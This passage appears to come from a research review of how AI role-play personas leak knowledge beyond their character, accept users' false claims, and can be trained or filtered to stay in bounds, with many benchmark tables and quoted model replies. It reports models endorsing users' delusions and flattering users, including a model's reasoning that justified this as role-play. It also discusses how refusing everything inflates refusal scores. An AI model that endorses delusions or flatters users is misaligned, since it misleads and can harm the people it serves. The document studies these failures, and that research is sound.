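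That definition sets a low bar for recognition, however. A correct answer to "Did Mira Sen hear the utterance?" shows that the model can recognise the boundary when asked, but not that it took the boundary into account while writing her reply. GPT-4o complied about eight times as often after answering the yes-or-no question, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost stopped leaking when it reasoned for longer. Both results would make sense if the models often don't check the boundary unless something prompts them to. This can't be the whole explanation, because the character who mentioned the parking lot had just stated the boundary by saying they couldn't understand a word.

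Whether a model fails to recognise a boundary or fails to keep to it also depends on the boundary. A model would almost certainly answer correctly if asked directly whether a smith in 1125 had ever seen a steam engine, so if the smith it plays remembers mending one, it probably failed to keep to a boundary it could recognise. Models don't reliably recognise less obvious boundaries, such as the year someone died or a scene in a novel that a character missed. The supper at cousin Aldith's is harder to classify, because a model that finds no conflict there hasn't overlooked anything in the profile.

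The smartphone questions come closest to testing whether a model accepts such claims, but they offer fixed answers and never have a user insist on a shared memory. A better test would ask a model whether this smith could have mended a steam engine, and in a separate conversation have the visitor thank him for mending one. If the model answered no but accepted the thanks when playing the smith, either sycophancy or storytelling could still explain it. In Zhang's scenes, Mira Sen's companion had only asked what she knew, which suggests that a model can ignore a boundary even without a false claim or a user who believes one.

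## Whether more capable or more creative models accept more

Among the small open models that Zhang tested, the larger ones leaked more, which suggests that ability itself might be the problem. A more capable model knows more about steam engines and can write a livelier memory of mending one, so perhaps it is also more likely to have the smith say "Aye". But most of the commercial models hardly leaked at all, which suggests the opposite.

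The claim is that if two models differ only in ability, the personas played by the more able one will accept a larger share of claims beyond their knowledge boundary. But ability can mean size, newness, reasoning or skill at fiction, and these lead to different predictions. A larger model has usually learned more facts that could leak into a character's replies, but it should also be better at working out what a character such as a smith in 1125 had never seen. A newer model has usually had different alignment training, so it might flatter users more or less than its predecessor did. Reasoning before a reply lets a model check the date in the character's profile, but it could also lead the model to justify ignoring that date. Skill at fiction could make a model build on the user's claim, or help it write a convincingly puzzled smith.

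Comparing models from different makers can't separate the effects of size, training data, alignment training and release date, because models such as GPT-4o and Llama differ in all of them. Companies also often don't publish the size of their commercial models. Comparisons within one maker's family are better, though a larger model may still have a different design or a later training cutoff.

### The monk who knew Christopher Nolan

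The most striking evidence for the claim comes from RPEval, a test built from thousands of invented characters and described in *Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025). In each scenario, another character says one thing to the model's character, and the model replies once. Most of the 9,018 scenarios test whether the model chooses the emotion or the yes-or-no decision that human volunteers chose for the same character. The other 241 test consistency, which a program scores by searching the reply for keywords that reveal knowledge the character shouldn't have.

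| Model | Decisions that matched the volunteers' | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.6% | 48.1% |

One persona is Ilya Petrov, a monk in a remote Russian monastery in 1125. A visitor asks him who directed the film *Inception*. GPT-4o's monk said that this concerned "events far beyond our time" and then credited Christopher Nolan. Llama's monk asked what this "Inception" was, and Gemini's monk stared at the visitor from under his hood. GPT-4o scored so low that El Boudouri and colleagues suspected a mistake in their test. They read its replies and found that it often just answered the question.

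A model with one billion parameters beat GPT-4o by 42 points. This may be partly because a small model knows less and so can't name a director it has never learned about. But Gemini 1.5 Pro made decisions about as well as GPT-4o and was ten times as consistent, so general ability can't explain GPT-4o's score. A more likely cause is something specific to GPT-4o, perhaps a strong tendency to answer questions.

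The test also measures leaks better than acceptance. A keyword search can catch Nolan's name, but it would probably miss a monk who said only that he had enjoyed the film. The results are from early 2025, and newer models from the same makers have since replaced all three.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

In *Conversational Non-Player Characters*, a 2024 University of Bologna thesis written with researchers at Leiden University, Alpi had three models play a goblin merchant, a scholar and a zombie cook in an unreleased video game. Each model gave 180 answers, and Alpi counted every "derailment", meaning a departure from the character, the game's world or the instructions. GPT-4, the largest model, had 24 derailments, while Llama 2 13B had 368 and Llama 2 70B had 481. Alpi concluded that larger models derail less, although the smaller Llama derailed less than the larger one.

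About 62% of these derailments broke rules about the form of the answer and had nothing to do with what the character knew. The models exceeded a limit of 50 words 307 times, and in other cases the scholar failed to rhyme or the zombie failed to add a stray "s" to his words. The models cited facts from the real world 52 times. Alpi found that a character had accepted the player's word without question in only 10 of the 540 answers.

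One of those 10 came from a question about why the Blades tribe had always won a tournament, though the profile doesn't say that it had. Llama 2 70B's scholar accepted the claim and wrote a long poem about the tribe's strength, while GPT-4's scholar replied, also in verse, that the Blades were "not always first past the post". Few of the other questions contained an unsupported claim, and this one came up only 27 times, so 10 out of 540 probably understates how often the models accepted such claims when a question contained one.

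The counts also depended on what each profile forbade. When asked who invented the laws of motion, GPT-4's zombie credited "some clever live one named Newton". Alpi lists this answer as faultless because the shortest version of the profile had no rule against mentioning the real world. The answer is a leak by the definitions used for the smith, since a character in a fantasy world could not know about Newton.

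GPT-4o is an even clearer case. It had the lowest consistency score in RPEval, and in the test by Han and colleagues it declined only 18.9% of the questions beyond a character's knowledge, fewer than any other model. But it looks unusually reliable in *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark that placed 20 characters, half established and half new, in group scenes with other characters from books. A judge compared each reply with one from GPT-4.1, and another model searched the judge's explanations for mentions of hallucination. Hallucination meant getting known facts wrong for established characters, and contradicting the profile or the scene for new ones. The table shows results in English.

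| Model | Reasoning | Role-play score | Hallucination, new characters | Hallucination, established characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 13.4 | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 14.0 | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 14.8 | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 27.3 | 8.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 22.8 | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 31.7 | 11.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | none | 24.7 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
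| o3 (OpenAI) | always on | 44.0 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

GPT-4o can do well here and badly on consistency in RPEval because the two tests reward nearly opposite behaviour. Recalling facts accurately helps a model avoid mistakes about an established character's world, but it doesn't help the model play the monk, who could not know a film director's name.

Of the available measures, Wu and colleagues' comes closest to measuring invention that contradicts the profile. Without reasoning, the Qwen3 models show no steady trend with size on this measure. Reasoning improved their role-play but also made them hallucinate more, which Wu and colleagues attribute to bolder replies and longer thinking. They describe a general trade-off between role-play skill and reliability, but o3 is an exception in English, with the best role-play score and nearly the lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4 Sonnet is a partial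 exception, since reasoning lowered its hallucination rate for new characters in Chinese from 3.8% to 2.1% but raised it slightly in English.

### Size and delusions

The broadest recent comparison of model sizes involves real users and no personas. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had drawn them into delusions and harmed them. They replayed stretches of up to 20 messages to newer models, which wrote their own reply to each user message. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. One of these, endorsing a delusion, closely resembles acceptance, because the user presents something false and the model treats it as true.

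| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Nano: 4.0% | Mini: 0.2% | GPT-5.4: 1.2% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 11.9% | Sonnet 4.6: 15.2% | Opus 4.7: 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite: 47.7% | not tested | Pro: 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | Flash-Lite: 61.9% | not tested | Pro: 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 9.0% | not tested | 397B: 19.4% |

Across all the models they tested, Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between delusion-linked behaviour and size, release date or reasoning. Larger models endorsed more delusions among the Qwen models but fewer within Gemini 3.1.

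Some differences within families are too large to be chance. On a broader score that combines four delusional behaviours, the larger Qwen model was 16 percentage points worse than the smaller one (95% confidence interval 12.8 to 19.7). But the two also differ in architecture, and the smaller one may have engaged less with what users told it. It discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the cases where it should have, the lowest rate of any model.

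Newer OpenAI models didn't improve steadily either. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of its replies, GPT-4o in 36.7%, GPT-4.1 in 32.1% and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. GPT-4o's rate may be somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-4o took part in most of the original conversations and the researchers picked out the stretches where it behaved badly.

High reasoning effort reduced GPT-5.4's delusional behaviours by 2.6 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The larger Qwen3.5 model's written reasoning shows one way that thinking can fail to help, because it often justified the reply by treating the conversation as creative writing or role-play. When one user talked about AI sentience, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was alive "within the narrative" through the user's love. This matches the storytelling explanation, although written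 reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused a reply.

Conversation length mattered about as much as some differences in model size. With 100 more earlier messages, GPT-5.4's broader delusional score rose by about 4 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Size also made little difference to how well assistants resisted the false shared memories that Hu and colleagues presented to them, which ranged from detailed scenes with dates and places to general statements the user claimed to have made before. Qwen3-32B has four times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, but with no stored memories to consult, it was hardly any better at resisting the false ones.

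### What skill at fiction predicts

Playing the smith partly means writing in the style of his period, which current models do very well. According to *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, GPT-6 can write a passage in the style of 1884 that a judge usually dates to within four years. But a model can get the smith's diction perfect and still have him remember a steam engine. *Chronologic* also cites Benjamin Breen's finding that even pre-training on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model a coherent view from that century.

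Narrating a game tests more of the same skills. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes narrators that contradicted recorded facts and revealed secrets too early, and reports that these faults persisted across models. Some narrators also resisted players for no reason instead of accepting whatever they claimed. In a story based on the film *Predator*, a player announced that he had started a ship's self-destruct sequence and its escape pod. The narrator replied, without explanation, that the sequence had halted and the pod was dormant.

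If creative writing depended on agreeing with the user, removing the agreement should make the writing worse. Ling, Kong and colleagues tested this on two small, older models in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). They told each model that it was a sycophantic assistant and collected its answers to 400 questions about language technology and politics. They then removed the instruction and trained the model to be less likely to give those answers. Because flattering answers tend to open with phrases like "You are absolutely right!", they gave the first 15 tokens little weight, so that the model couldn't succeed just by dropping the opening.

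| Model | Agreed with the user on philosophy | Creative-writing score | New version's stories preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.8% → 43.2% | 40.2 → 42.0 | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.1% → 83.7% | 31.1 → 34.2 | 70.5% |

The philosophy questions were not part of the training. Random answers would have agreed with the user 36.5% of the time, so Llama lost most of its tendency to agree. Both models also wrote slightly better fiction by one measure and much better by the other. The second measure uses a model trained on people's preferences between stories, which may have given the stories higher scores more for lacking gushing prose than for any gain in imagination.

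Less agreement doesn't always bring better writing. When Ling and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning instead, Llama agreed less often, but its creative-writing score fell from 40.2 to 30.5. Creativity can evidently rise or fall as agreement falls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a creative model has to be agreeable. The experiment didn't involve a persona, and it changed agreement to see the effect on creativity. Nobody seems to have tested the reverse in role-play by making a model more creative and counting the false claims its characters accept.

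The evidence linking creativity to making things up is stronger. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for the parts of two small models that mattered most for writing stories. They replaced the output of one part at a time with its average value and measured how much less creative the stories became. They then made the same replacements while the models answered trivia and search-engine questions. Replacing the output of several of the ten parts most important for creativity made the answers more accurate, and the improvement was far larger than replacing the output of randomly chosen parts usually produced.

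Glazer and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal state that separated imaginative stories from plain ones. Steering a model towards imaginative writing made its trivia answers less accurate, and steering it the other way made them more accurate. When playing the smith, the more imaginative version might invent more about last spring. But the plainer version could use its better recall to give answers the smith couldn't know, so reducing creativity isn't an obvious way to keep a persona within the limits of its knowledge.

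Creativity and the tendency to make up facts don't always rise together either. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) compares methods for reducing factual errors in models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Ideas became more varied and original when the model wrote questions to check its own draft and then revised it. Another method, which adjusts word choice by comparing the model's earlier and later layers, reduced creativity.

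### Whether ability makes things worse before it makes them better

The table brings together the best evidence for each meaning of ability. Where the source didn't test personas, the entry says "assistants".

| Meaning of ability | Leaks | Acceptance | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, within a family | Rose with size among small models, then fell in the largest Gemma-4 (Zhang) | No reliable trend in assistants (Moore and colleagues) | No steady trend in Qwen3 (Wu and colleagues) |
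| Newer, from one maker | GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-4o overall, but worse on people from other worlds (Han and colleagues) | Rose and then fell in OpenAI's assistants (Moore and colleagues) | No suitable comparison |
| More reasoning | Little change in most open models, a large fall in Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Zhang) | Fewer false claims accepted by assistants (Sathyanathan and colleagues), but no clear change with delusions (Moore and colleagues) | Rose in Qwen3, mixed in Claude 4 Sonnet (Wu and colleagues) |
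| Better at fiction | No suitable comparison | Assistants trained to agree less wrote better stories (Ling and colleagues) | Parts used for creative writing also caused factual errors in assistants (Glazer and colleagues) |

The results may conflict because failures first rise with ability and then fall. The weakest models would leak little because they can't retrieve the fact or work it into a reply. Models of middling ability could do both but couldn't hold the fact back, and the strongest would have learned to withhold it. Zhang's results for the Gemma-4 family fit this pattern, as do DelusionEval's results for OpenAI's assistants over time. Alpi's three models fit it too, although they differed mainly in how well they counted words and followed rules about form.

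In other results, larger or newer models did no better than smaller or older ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large, recent model, leaked about as much as far smaller models. In Han and colleagues' test, the small Qwen3-8B declined 59.5% of the out-of-bounds questions, while GPT-5.5 declined 45.2%. With simulated fifth-graders, GPT-5.4 was slightly less realistic than the much older GPT-4o-mini. A model's general ranking among users was also a poor predictor of how well it could play a villain.

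Results from a few models can easily suggest a relationship between ability and failure that doesn't exist. If ability made no difference, the middle one of three models would still have the highest failure rate a third of the time. Claude's models show that pattern in DelusionEval, but among the GPT-5.4 models the middle one does best. The commercial models that leaked least in Zhang's scenes can't be compared by size, because their sizes aren't public, and their results may come more from training on following instructions than from general ability.

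Few results show whether a persona's acceptance of such claims changes with the model's size or capability. SHARP reported that sycophancy grew with size in models trained for role-play, but it counted neutral replies as sycophantic. In RoleKE-Bench, the benchmark with Beethoven's violin teacher, Llama 3 70B handled users' mistakes about six points better than Llama 3 8B, though some of the failures were leaks. Both tests date from 2024. Zhang's experiments include recent models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but they test only leaks. Nobody appears to have tested whether either model, playing a smith, would accept the claim about the uncle's engine.

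## What attempted remedies show about the causes

A remedy can work without revealing what caused the problem. For example, training a model on thousands of dialogues in which a medieval smith is puzzled by mention of the steam engine would probably stop the model from playing a smith who remembers it, whether the cause was storytelling, sycophancy or a gap in refusal training. A remedy is better evidence about the cause if the proposed explanations imply different results for it, or if it works on some kinds of claim and fails on others.

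### Scenes of ignorance

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained nine copies of LLaMA 7B, a small early model from Meta, to play one character each, among them Beethoven, Spartacus and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 generated scenes from each character's life based on their Wikipedia page, then turned them into scripts that included the character's thoughts. There were about 1,600 scenes per character on average.

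The researchers also included fewer than 100 "protective scenes" for each character. In each, someone with a name like Lily or Miles subtly tries to provoke the character into saying things the real person never would. The instructions suggested asking about invented relationships and things that didn't exist in the character's time, which would cover both the supper at cousin Aldith's and the steam engine. The character should respond with ignorance and bewilderment.

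When an interviewer asked how to write a sorting program in Python, a model trained to play Beethoven without protective scenes answered. When the training included those scenes, the model replied in character that he didn't understand and asked for an explanation. Fewer than 100 scenes can't have taught the model much about the history of computing, so it could probably already tell that Beethoven wouldn't know Python. If this result held generally, a lack of practice at playing a character's ignorance would be a likelier cause than an inability to recognize what the character wouldn't know.

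However, this comparison is based on one question. In RoleBreak's wider test, protective training lowered Llama-3-8b's rate of character hallucination by only five percentage points, so the learned habit of showing ignorance may not generalize well.

Other replies from the trained characters were mixed. When asked about the car he drove yesterday, Spartacus described a fast chariot that was expensive to maintain. He replaced the car with something from his own time but still accepted that he had gone for a drive. Voldemort denied ever having taken a plane, but named *The Wizard of Oz* as his favourite film. ChatGPT, given only a written description of Spartacus, had him ask what a car was. The protective scenes may therefore have taught a small model something a larger one could already do.

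### Whether the lesson carries to new characters

Each copy of Character-LLM played only one person, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model that learns to play Beethoven without knowledge he couldn't have had will do the same for a smith. Tang, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *ERABAL*, trained models on many characters and tested them on others.

GPT-4 wrote each training question by changing a fact from a description of the character and asking something that assumed the changed fact was true, like the question about Beethoven's violin teacher. It then wrote a good reply based on the original fact and a bad one based on the changed fact. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the dialogues and found that 74% of these questions hid the false information completely.

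The models first learned to imitate the good replies. Preference training then made the good reply to each question more likely than the bad one, which accepts the false premise. This directly trains the models not to go along with the user.

In one test, researchers trained models on 8,369 dialogues with 100 characters and tested them on 90 new ones. GPT-4 then guessed which of four characters had given each reply. It was right for 62% of Baichuan2-13B's replies, up from 44% before training, and 61% of Mistral-7B's, up from 45%. Training on RoleBench, an ordinary role-play collection with 20 times as many dialogues, hardly changed the results. But this test doesn't measure whether models accept false claims, because a model can sound like Beethoven and still accept a false claim about who taught him violin.

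A second, more relevant test measured how accurately the models turned down questions outside a character's knowledge. ERABAL's training set now had 16,932 dialogues with 190 characters, none of whom appeared in the test.

| Extra training | Baichuan2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary role-play (RoleBench) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Refusing questions meant for other characters (DITTO's method) | 0.77 | 0.83 |
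| ERABAL, imitating good replies | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ERABAL, with preference training | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The improvement carried over to new characters. It also carried over, to some extent, to questions about subjects the character couldn't know, even though ERABAL's trick questions came from changed facts about a character. But more than half of Baichuan2's gain came from training to imitate ordinary role-play data, which contained no such trick questions. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from general practice at playing a part.

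If learning to be chat assistants had taught both models to agree with users, preference training, which gave them practice at preferring a correction, should have helped. It raised both scores by 0.04, less than imitation had. This is evidence against sycophancy as the main cause, but it is weak because a second round of training often adds less than the first.

The amount of training data and the model's ability both seem to matter. When Tang, Ou and colleagues trained LLaMA models on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of their data, nearly every score kept rising quickly as the data increased. Larger models also did better, though their rejection scores levelled off above 13 billion parameters.

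The training lowered Baichuan2's scores on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, from 2.97 to 2.76 for empathy and from 2.66 to 2.25 for communication skills. Its score for knowledge hallucination, which one might have expected the training to improve, stayed at about 2.8.

### Learning when to answer

A model trained only on examples of ignorance may learn to claim ignorance of everything. In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore mixed several kinds of reply. They created 10,200 characters and used a similarity search to match each one with questions from a large collection. Each question came with passages that might contain the answer. They treated the best match as within the character's knowledge and the worst as outside it. For Jessica Thompson, a local business owner, the best match was about resilience and the worst was about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

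When a question was within their knowledge, the characters answered it or, if the passages didn't contain the answer, said so. When a question was outside their knowledge, some refused to answer, while others admitted that the subject was beyond them but offered to try. The smith could say, for example, that he knows nothing of engines but can look for the crack if the thing is iron.

Lu and colleagues trained two small models on this data, along with other role-play and instruction data. The table compares them with the standard chat versions of the same models. The middle column gives the share of replies that correctly answered questions the character could know about or refused those it could not. The last column covers cases where the system prompt banned subjects, for example by allowing only questions about the weather.

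| Model | Kept to the character's knowledge | Obeyed a ban in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard chat version | 68.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 67.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation and preference training | 74.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard chat version | 63.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation | 70.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, imitation and preference training | 72.8% | 90.5% |

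The training examples taught the models to obey an explicit ban, so their earlier failure to do so probably came mostly from lack of practice. The examples helped much less when a model had to work out what the character could know. On that task, the standard Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.3% without this training, higher than either small model, which suggests that ability matters more there. But size doesn't reliably substitute for training, since the standard Qwen2.5 72B scored only 65.5%.

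These knowledge boundaries are very rough. A business owner may well know how to convert Fahrenheit, and she has the passages containing the answer in front of her. Her refusal to read them out is more about staying within her usual subjects than about ignorance. It is much clearer that the smith would not know about steam engines.

Some of the training data may teach a model to abandon a character's knowledge limits. In the follow-up dialogues, after the character refuses a question, the user declares that the character's knowledge is limitless and demands an answer. If the character refused because the subject was beyond them, the training example has them give way and try to answer. After training, Llama's score on these dialogues rose from 48.8% to 90.5%. Giving way makes sense if the user has the right to change the rules of the role-play, but a model trained this way might have a smith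 discuss steam engines because a visitor insisted.

### Rewarding several qualities at once

After training a model on examples, *MOA* adds reinforcement learning, using the rubric that favours refusing questions beyond a character's knowledge.

For each question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes several replies. Before each one, it reasons in the character's voice about what the character feels, knows and wants. A stronger commercial model writes one more reply. GPT-4o then scores all the replies for basic dialogue, knowledge of the persona, and style.

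These scores can conflict. A long answer in bullet points may score well on knowledge but sound nothing like a medieval smith. Averaging hides these conflicts because replies scoring (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) all have the same average. A method that uses the average will reinforce the third reply, which fails on the first quality, as much as the others, even when that is the quality the model most needs to improve.

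MOA instead focuses on one quality at a time. It fits a straight line to the recent average scores for each quality, uses the line to predict the current average, and subtracts this prediction from the actual figure:

u = actual average − predicted average

Suppose the line predicts 0.60 for knowledge and 0.70 for style, and the actual averages are 0.66 and 0.71. Then *u* is 0.06 for knowledge and 0.01 for style, so MOA gives knowledge more weight in this step. It then trains only on the largest group of replies in which a higher knowledge score always goes with a higher weighted total.

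On RoleMRC's test of whether replies fit the character's knowledge, the model scored 0.49 after imitation training and 0.67 after MOA. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which averages the scores, it reached only 0.51. GPT-4o scored 0.46.

This counts against the idea that the model only lacked examples, because its imitation training had already included many from RoleMRC. Rewarding good replies wasn't enough on its own either. The researchers think this is because imitation training had left the model's replies too uniform. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies a model already produces, so it can't reward the smith for asking "A what?" if he never asks it.

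MOA added in-character reasoning and better replies from another model. On PersonaGym, another role-play benchmark, these additions raised the average score from 4.34 to 4.70 out of 5, and the method for balancing different qualities raised it only slightly further, to 4.75. The in-character reasoning may help because it leads the model to work out what the character knows before replying. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-4o complied far more often after a similar prompt.

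MOA's training and test questions both came partly from RoleMRC, so the improvement might not extend to false memories or other new kinds of claim. The method also takes more computation than scoring by fixed rules, because a strong model has to judge every reply.

### Checking a reply against the story

Other remedies restrict the knowledge a model can use without changing its training. If general knowledge causes the failures, this should reduce them. RoleFact, the method from Sadeq and colleagues, applies the restriction after the model has drafted a reply.

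The model writes the draft using a character profile and relevant passages from the story's script. It then splits the draft into individual facts and checks whether the passages support each one. If they don't, the model judges several times, from its own knowledge, whether the story supports the fact. The fact stays only if

k / m ≥ 0.6

where *m* is the number of checks and *k* is the number that came out in favour. With ten checks, a fact with six votes would stay and a fact with five would go. Finally, the model rewrites the reply without the unsupported facts, and may correct a false assumption in the question.

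In one example, a user asked Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock, a character from *Star Trek*, influenced his decisions in the Clone Wars. Without RoleFact, Anakin accepted the friendship. With it, he denied the friendship and credited his mentor Obi-Wan instead. Few tests of role-play include a persona rejecting a false past supplied by the user.

On 18,000 questions designed to mislead characters, the share of GPT-3.5's stated facts that the story supported rose from 61% to 72%, while the number of supported facts per reply barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.7. A stricter version that removed everything missing from the retrieved passages reached only 65%, with 2.8 supported facts per reply. People also thought the stricter version imitated the character's way of speaking less well.

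RoleFact also reduced leaks about later events, such as a first-year Harry Potter discussing the Patronus charm, which he has not yet learned. In interviews about particular scenes, these leaks fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 GPT-3.5 replies. Raising the confidence threshold reduced them further but made the replies less informative. This is fairly direct evidence for the general-knowledge explanation, because leaks decreased as the method allowed less of the model's general knowledge into the replies.

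But the model also needs general knowledge to stay within the story. When the researchers anonymized the prompts so the model could use less of what it knew, the share of supported facts fell from 72% to 56%.

RoleFact would help less with the smith, because he has no script. His short profile supports neither the claim about the steam engine nor the one about his breakfast, so a strict check would remove both. If the model checked claims for plausibility instead, it would probably remove the steam engine and keep the breakfast, but it might also keep the supper at cousin Aldith's.

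### A separate memory for each character

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ReverieMem, a system that controls what the model receives before it writes. ReverieMem turns a novel into separate memories for its characters. Each character has first-person summaries of the scenes they were in and access to a shared store of facts, where each fact is labelled with the characters who could know it.

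A character can know a fact because they took part in an event, witnessed it, belong to a group that shares the information, or live in a world where everybody knows it. In the Sherlock Holmes novel *A Study in Scarlet*, for example, Drebber goes to Euston Station. The label for this event lists Stangerson, who travelled with him, and Jefferson Hope, who followed them, as characters who know about it.

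When someone asks a character a question, ReverieMem finds relevant scenes from that character's past and searches only the facts labeled with the character's name. It can search several times if something is missing. The model then writes the reply, with instructions to admit ignorance if the memories don't contain an answer. A third store holds examples of how the character speaks in different moods.

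To test the system, the researchers wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them but not to the other 1,944. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge." For example, Dr Seward in *Dracula* should know where his escaped patient went, because he found the man, but not whom Lucy imitated in private, because she wrote that only in her diary.

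The overall score combines recall, the share of the first group that the character answers correctly, with refusal, the share of the second group that it declines:

score = (N + M) / (N/r + M/f)

*N* and *M* are the numbers of recall and refusal questions, and *r* and *f* are the character's accuracy on each. The score is a weighted harmonic mean, so it is low if either accuracy is low and zero if either is zero. ReverieMem's score is 4,386 / (2,442/0.681 + 1,944/0.812), or 73.3%.

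All the systems in the table used the same model, GPT-5 mini.

| What the model received | Recall | Refusal | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Profile and passages from the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem without the labels | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem with random labels | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |
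| ReverieMem without the store of facts | 10.8% | 93.1% | 17.8% |

Giving the model passages from the whole book greatly improved recall but made it answer nearly every question it should have declined. Adding ReverieMem's labels made it decline more often, although the stored facts were the same. The model evidently tends to use relevant information in its prompt regardless of who is supposed to know it, as Zhang found with the overheard Spanish.

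The test favours ReverieMem because the same judgements about who could know a fact determine both the system's labels and the test's correct answers. The researchers checked these judgements themselves and say independent checks are still needed. ReverieMem also takes more than twice as long to reply as a model with only a profile, and each novel has to be processed beforehand.

### What a filter can't remove

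Filtering the prompt stopped the leaks completely in Zhang's scenes, because the model had no other way of learning where the glove was. But the model may remember the plot of a novel like *Dracula* from its training. ReverieMem's characters still answered 18.8% of the questions they should have declined. Some of these answers may have come from the model's memory of the books, and others from guessing.

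A filter can't delete the user's question, but it could replace "steam engine" with a made-up word that neither the model nor the smith would recognise. If the smith then asked what it was, that would support the general-knowledge explanation. If he still claimed to remember mending it, storytelling or sycophancy would be more likely.

ReverieMem's test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because its questions are based on facts from the novels. A character that answers one of these questions has leaked knowledge or guessed, but it hasn't accepted a false claim from the user.

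### The cost of refusing too much

Removing ReverieMem's store of facts gave the best refusal rate in the table, but the characters then answered only about a tenth of the questions whose answers they should have known. A high refusal rate can mislead. If a test for the smith had 60 questions he could answer, such as how to harden a blade, and 40 he couldn't, such as how to seal a boiler, a model that refused every question would be right on all 40 but answer none of the 60.

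| Smith | Recall | Refusal | All questions handled correctly | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 60 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40% | 0% |
| Answers everything correctly | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 60% | 0% |
| Usually tells the difference | 45 of 60 (75%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 77% | 76.9% |

The smith who refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless to talk to. A simple average of his two rates would still give him 50%. The third smith's combined score is 100 / (60/0.75 + 40/0.80), or 76.9%.

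A remedy that raises refusal may have improved the model's sense of what a character knows, or just made it more reluctant to answer, so refusal alone is not enough to judge it. In ReverieMem, random labels lowered refusal only from 81.2% to 77.2%, but recall fell from 68.1% to 30.5% because the characters no longer had access to facts they should have known.

The combined score also leaves out questions that call for invention, such as what the smith had for supper. A smith could score 100% on both recall and refusal and still be as dull as Lars, the museum persona whom visitors liked less than the freer Erik. Narrator Mode reduced errors without making characters much worse at ordinary conversation, and so did Liu and colleagues' editing of the model's internal state.

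### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it targets | Size of the effect | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective scenes (Shao and colleagues) | Lack of practice at showing ignorance | Corrected Beethoven's reply about Python; 54% character hallucinations in RoleBreak, against 59% without role-play training | Why the trained Spartacus still accepted that he had gone for a drive |
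| Trick questions with good and bad replies (*ERABAL*) | A habit of going along with false premises | Accuracy in turning down unknown questions rose from 0.72 to 0.88 and from 0.77 to 0.89 | How much of the gain came from general role-play practice |
| Answering, refusing and attempting (Lu and colleagues) | Lack of practice at deciding when to answer | Gains of 6.5 and 9.1 points in keeping to the character's knowledge | Why explicit bans improved so much more than limits implied by the character |
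| Balancing several rewards (*MOA*) | Training that doesn't reward keeping to the character's knowledge | Rose from 0.49 to 0.67 on RoleMRC | Whether the rewards, the reasoning or the borrowed replies made the difference |
| Checking facts after a draft, or RoleFact (Sadeq and colleagues) | General knowledge entering the reply | Supported facts rose from 61% to 72%; leaks about later events fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies | Why a persona accepts plausible memories that no script can disprove |
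| Labelled memories, or ReverieMem (Tang, Zhang and colleagues) | Access to facts the character shouldn't have | Refusal rose from 49.8% to 81.2% when the same facts had labels | Why a persona accepts false claims in the user's own words |
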